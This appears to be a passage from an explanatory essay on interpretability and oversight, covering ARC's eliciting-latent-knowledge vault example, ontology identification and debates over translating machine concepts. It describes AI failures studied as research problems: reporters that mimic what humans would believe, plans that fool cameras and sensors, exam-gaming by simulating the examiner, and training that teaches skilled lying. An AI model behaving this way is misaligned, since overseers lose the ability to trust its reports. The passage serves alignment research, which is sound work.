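Even some human skills may have no short explanation. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes uses the example of a charismatic salesperson to suggest that people might never understand some entries in a world-model, however long they studied them.

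One of the salesperson's thousands of heuristics might be to pause, and then mention the delivery date, if a customer glances at the door after hearing the price. Once somebody has noticed this heuristic, it is easy to state. But 3,000 heuristics form about 4.5 million pairs that could affect each other, and a manual covering them all would be too long to use. A psychologist might explain why each heuristic works, but the skill as a whole may have no explanation shorter than the list. This is a difficulty for Deutsch's argument, because understanding each heuristic separately wouldn't give anyone the skill.

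Still, apprentices learn to sell by watching and practising, so people can acquire the skill even if nobody can put it into words. But an apprentice may close as many sales as the teacher using different heuristics, and be equally unable to describe them. A machine's skills could also be much harder to learn this way, because nobody could practise as much as the machine has.

### From shared to unreachable

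These arguments suggest a scale rather than a single line between translatable and alien concepts.

| Grade | What people can do | Best example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Already shared | Recognise the concept once they find it | "Mine", "yours" and "empty" in the Othello network |
| Expressible in existing words | Combine concepts they already have | Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample |
| Learnable with new words and practice | Acquire a concept that has no equivalent | Galois's groups, and perhaps some of AlphaZero's chess concepts |
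| Usable only with tools | Apply the concept with a computer, but not reason with it unaided | Image patterns that help networks tell cats from dogs but that people don't notice |
| Unreachable | At most, detect that a machine uses something and observe its effects | None |

The examples in the top two grades are fairly secure, although Tao's account covers only Fable's result. Many human ideas from history belong in the third grade, but the evidence for machine concepts there comes mostly from one small chess study. The image patterns are only provisionally in the fourth grade, since someone may yet find a good description of them. The "drell" example would also belong there if it were real.

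Optimists and pessimists can agree on what people can do with a concept like "drell" but disagree on whether people understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong principle allows tools, so an optimist could count "drell" as understandable. A pessimist could reply that only the person and the computer together understand it, which was also the objection to Einstein's pencil.

To find candidates for the last grade, researchers would have to look beyond familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have found mostly human concepts partly because their methods search for them, so the lack of alien ones so far is weak evidence that none exist. They propose starting with structures that recur across many contexts and change the model's behaviour in specific ways when edited. Such a structure becomes a candidate if it stays stable but every attempt to label it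 gives weak or inconsistent results.

A model might contain a structure that is active for a broken promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in a piece of music and an exception that reverses a legal rule. "Violated expectation" would be a rough label, but the model might be tracking something more specific. Failing to find a better label wouldn't show that the structure is beyond human explanation, because it might be several features mixed together, as many unlabelled features seem to be, or a concept that people haven't learned yet.

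Testing whether a candidate concept is beyond human explanation would require serious attempts to teach it. Researchers could ask people and the best available AI systems to write explanations, then test whether readers can predict when the structure will be active and what will happen if someone switches it off. A second group could practise on thousands of examples with feedback, and a third could try to learn the concept with the help of computers. Planted concepts could again provide a comparison, some with short definitions that are hard to spot and some based on random tables. If volunteers learned the hard concepts that had short definitions but made no progress on the candidate, even with tools, the evidence that it is beyond human explanation would be much stronger.

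If a network learned a concept from the world, researchers could report only that every explanation so far had failed, which would not prove that the concept is beyond explanation. Attempts to explain Galois's theory had also failed by 1831, but mathematicians later came to understand it. Researchers have stronger evidence when they plant a random table in a network, because they can show by counting that the table almost certainly has no short description.

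## How much of a world-model must be translated for people to oversee it?

Perhaps only a small part of the world-model must be translated. People who oversee a machine mostly want answers to questions they can already ask, such as whether a plan will kill anyone, and they could get these answers with most of the machine's concepts unlabelled. But the few translations they relied on would have to stay accurate in cases that nobody could check. Some dangers may also involve concepts that people don't know to ask about.

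This goal is more modest than Explanatory Optimism, which is about understanding everything important in a model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls it narrow elicitation. The report presents the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. ARC wants a model to answer questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. The model wouldn't have to explain new concepts or decide borderline cases.

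They think this may be enough because people who stay safe and in control can work out the harder questions later. The model doesn't need a perfect definition of "alive", because if it becomes unclear whether people are still alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, but it does need to distinguish between different reasons why things look normal. For example, a machine might describe the world as constantly changing fields and have no concept of a chair that persists over time. If you ask it whether this is the chair you sat on a minute ago, it should still distinguish a chair nobody has touched from a replacement that someone chose because it looks identical.

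### The guarded diamond

To illustrate the problem, Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. Its predictor uses the camera's video so far to predict what the camera will show next if the AI takes a proposed series of actions. People rate these predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly.

Many of the possible action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the predicted video would look perfect. Yet the predictor must represent the picture somehow, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report such facts.

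The obvious method is to add a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also be right in harder ones. But at least two very different reporters would do well in training.

A direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the room. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

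| What happens | Is the diamond in the room? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a picture that soon falls down | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a picture that nobody could detect | No | No | Yes |

People can't label the last case correctly, so it can't be in the training data. Both reporters fit the other three equally well, so the training score gives no reason to prefer the translator. Labelling mistakes would favour the simulator. If people mislabelled 100 of 10,000 examples, a perfect human simulator would reproduce their mistakes and match all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator would match only 9,900.

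### Attempts to get the translator

People could improve the data by tampering with the camera themselves and labelling the results. They would know what happened even if other people watching the video didn't. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would fail on these examples, but one that simulated an observer who thought of every trick known to people would pass. It could still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

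Another approach is to penalise some property of the human simulator, such as its complexity, since it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. A complexity penalty favours the translator only if translating is simpler than simulating a person. That may stop being true as the predictor grows, because the translation might get more complicated while human reasoning doesn't. If simulating a person took a million numbers, the penalty would favour a translator that needed 100,000 but not one that needed 10 million.

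Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that use the results of the predictor's late computations, because the predicted video comes last and only the simulator should need it. Their counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering will succeed, this result implies that people will believe the diamond is safe, but doesn't determine whether it will be. A reporter could therefore answer "yes" early and still be reporting what people will believe.

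The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to several entries, in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers. The reporter uses those numbers to pick a situation that fits the video, then answers as if that situation were real. It doesn't translate the predictor's internal state, even though its answers depend on that state as a translator's would.

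These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a bad reporter. ARC rejected any method that could fail in a conceivable case, because it wanted one that would keep working however capable models became. Christiano gave a 50% chance that such a method is possible. A method without this guarantee might still work on every system people actually build.

In 2026 Anthropic still listed the problem among alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, as opposed to those with public benchmarks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and using them to detect misalignment, according to *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director. One of its researchers wrote that ARC's theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. ARC has also developed ways to estimate certain averages by analysing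 a problem's structure, which compete with the usual method of random sampling. This work may help to explain networks, but it is far from producing a trustworthy reporter for the vault.

Experiments have made more progress on the narrower task of extracting secret knowledge from language models. MATS, a research training programme, describes a benchmark in which an AI auditor attempts this. The best technique was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. Tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, also helped, but less. In such tests the researchers know the secret and can check the auditor's answer, which nobody could do with undetectable tampering.

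### Pointing at "diamond"

Giving a machine a goal requires a translation too, and it must still work when the machine's model changes. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a machine that is meant to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined simply as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or how the machine's model represents it.

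Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they fix the model's format by hand. Each atom has a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to, and carbon is type 6. The machine's goal is to increase the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

Then the machine finds evidence of nuclear physics. If it can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation may be that an enormous computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and the diamonds we know would not count toward its goal. If it can switch to nuclear physics, its new model may contain no type-6 atoms, in which case its goal would no longer refer to anything.

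We want the machine to conclude that carbon atoms were atoms with six protons all along. De Blanc's maps between old and new models are one attempt to automate this step, but they are practical only for small models. A better model can also raise new questions. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the most common kind of carbon but forms the same bonds, so should diamond made from it count? The answer depends on what people wanted, and they may never have thought about it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

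The problem also arises if a machine finds a more efficient way to store what it already represents, because the programmers would then have to find its concept of "diamond" again. Arbital expects this to happen much sooner than a discovery of new physics.

The programmers could search the machine's world-model for diamond by its structure and repeat the search after every revision of the model. A description that mentioned only the four bonds of each atom would also match silicon crystals, so it would have to include something about carbon. The programmers could instead define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This definition doesn't depend on any theory of physics, but a picture has many causes, including the camera, and some pictures show fakes. The machine could ask its programmers about unclear cases, as long as it could still identify them in its revised model.

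A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the example makes the problem look stranger than it is, because nobody would define a real goal in terms of a fixed model of physics. The machine, they argue, could relearn what "diamond" means after its model of physics was revised, using the same process by which it first learned the word. This is a good reply for systems that learn language from examples. But the examples would come from people, so the machine might instead learn "what people would call a diamond", as in the vault problem.

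### A mind made of quantum fields

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) considers what would follow if human concepts had no accurate translation into a machine's terms. People couldn't reliably instruct the machine, and reading its internals would provide only weak clues that might fail in new situations. Wentworth doesn't expect this, but gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky, who does, is basically right. Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* still treats the question of which concepts different minds will share as the main bottleneck for interpretability and many other approaches.

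In the discussion of his 2024 post, Wentworth gave the extreme example of a system that represents the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model includes all the particles that make up people, so it could predict people perfectly without ever using a concept such as "person" or "company". He doesn't think a real system would work this way.

A sceptic replied that such a system must be able to translate, since it could answer our questions. Wentworth answered that it could pass an exam by simulating the examiner and finding which marks on paper lead to a high score, without considering what the questions mean. Another participant added that this works only while there is an examiner to simulate. A system trained on a philosopher's judgements might have learned to predict sound waves in one room, or the contents of one computer's memory. Once the philosopher left the room, these predictions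 would no longer indicate what the philosopher would approve of.

The example assumes practically unlimited computing power. A real system has to take shortcuts, and Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that the best shortcuts for predicting people involve human concepts. People behave roughly as if they pursue goals, so a good predictor of people should represent those goals fairly explicitly. It should even represent the values that people describe but don't live up to, because these affect what they say. Similarly, knowing the right answers to a maths test helps to predict students' mistakes.

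This is a strong reason to expect human concepts somewhere in a capable model, but it doesn't show which of them people would find. A model of the vault and its owner would include both whether the diamond is safe and the owner's belief that it is, and both use the concept of a diamond. A reporter connected to the owner's belief would be a human simulator, and a good model of people would make that reporter easier to build. Bushnaq also says that the machine's own goals needn't resemble the human values it represents.

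Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is less absolute than the position Wentworth attributes to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", since a machine may have nothing like human effort. He thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts. If he is right, people could translate "Is the diamond in the room?" fairly easily, but not "Would we be happy with this outcome if we understood it?"

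### Running a plan forward

People could run a plan in the world-model and look at the result instead of reading the plan. One of Byrnes's readers proposed this for a brain-like AI whose world-model is separate from the part that chooses actions. Developers would simulate the results of a given way of choosing actions, and discard it if the simulation showed 200 million deaths, or many more deaths than ordinary human behaviour would cause.

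Byrnes replied with the example of 10 million unlabelled nodes. The simulation would produce another long list of node numbers, and someone would still have to work out whether it included mass death. Having people read every plan would also slow the machine down enormously, and an automatic inspector would need the missing procedure for interpreting the nodes.

His objection is right about reading the simulation's internal state, but the model can also predict what cameras and other instruments would show. People can read those predictions without labelling any nodes. However, they would then be in the same position as the people who rate videos of the vault. If another AI read the internal state for them, they would need a reason to trust its translation.

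More predicted observations would help people oversee the model. It could predict what would happen if someone opened the vault and weighed the stone, even if nobody planned to. The death of 200 million people would leave evidence in far more places than the theft of one diamond, so it would be much harder to hide. But a system that chooses plans by how well they do on these imagined tests may find harmful plans that pass them. Developers could keep some tests out of the search, although a harmful plan might pass those too. Christiano and colleagues similarly support having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them against a sophisticated system.

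### Predictors of things people understand

Another of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a brain seems to work without interpreting its own thoughts. In Byrnes's theory, the brainstem and hypothalamus steer behaviour, but they can't interpret a chess grandmaster's thoughts during a game. They receive simple predictions from "thought assessors", which learn to estimate how a thought bears on things relevant to steering. People could train similar predictors for outcomes they understand, such as the Earth's future climate, and read only those predictions.

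The labels would then come from the training signal, because a predictor trained on thermometer readings predicts thermometer readings, whatever concepts it uses. When Byrnes revised his essay in March 2026, he added a version in which a machine produces a scorecard for each thought, with entries such as honesty and rule-following. He argued that people already know honesty is good, so having a person grade every card would have little point. A program could grade the cards and keep up with the machine.

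This solves the problem of speed, but the scores could still be wrong. Forecasters can check a climate forecast against later measurements and use the errors to improve the next one, but no instrument measures honesty. People would have to label examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and they can label a lie only if they notice it, so the entry called "honesty" might measure whether people would notice a lie. Byrnes makes the same point about rewards, arguing that punishing an AI for the lies people catch may teach it to lie more skilfully.

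The reader who made the proposal also conceded that listing everything people need or want might be too hard. A climate predictor can be perfectly accurate without providing any information about a new disease.

### Few translations or many

How much people need to translate depends on what they want to do with the model.

| Use | How much needs translating | What happens if people miss a concept |
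|---|---|---|
| Answering a specific question, such as whether the diamond is in the room | Little, but it must be accurate in unusual cases | No harm, unless the answer depends on it |
| Keeping a goal attached to the right thing | Little, but it needs checking after every revision | No harm, unless the goal involves it |
| Looking for faults or surprises | As much as possible | One fault may go unnoticed |
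| Learning the machine's science, or why its plan works | A lot, including concepts that build on each other | Part of the explanation is missing |
| Showing that a plan has no serious harmful effects | Everything that could reveal such an effect | The whole check can fail |

Narrow elicitation covers the first two rows, where a few translations could be enough. They would have to be very accurate, because a system that searches for highly rated plans also selects for mistakes in the ratings. Suppose a reporter misses the harm in one of every 1,000 harmful plans. That may be acceptable for a single plan, but if the search produces a million harmful plans, about 1,000 will look safe, and the system may choose one of them.

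A translation can be less accurate and less complete if people use it only to look for faults. The descriptions that led researchers to the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies were useful even though many of their details were wrong, because the researchers could confirm the fault independently. A method that found only a tenth of a model's faults would still be worth using.

The last use is the most demanding, but people may not need to translate the cause of a harm if they can recognise its effects. They could reject a plan that would kill many people even if they didn't understand the chemistry involved. This fails when the effects are also hard to recognise. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a virus that slowly changes people's values but has few noticeable effects at first. A reporter could truthfully answer that everyone will be alive, healthy and well fed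 tomorrow, and people reading its answers might mistake the change in their values for ordinary chance. Narrow elicitation would not reveal this change, so Christiano and colleagues hope to protect people from it in other ways.
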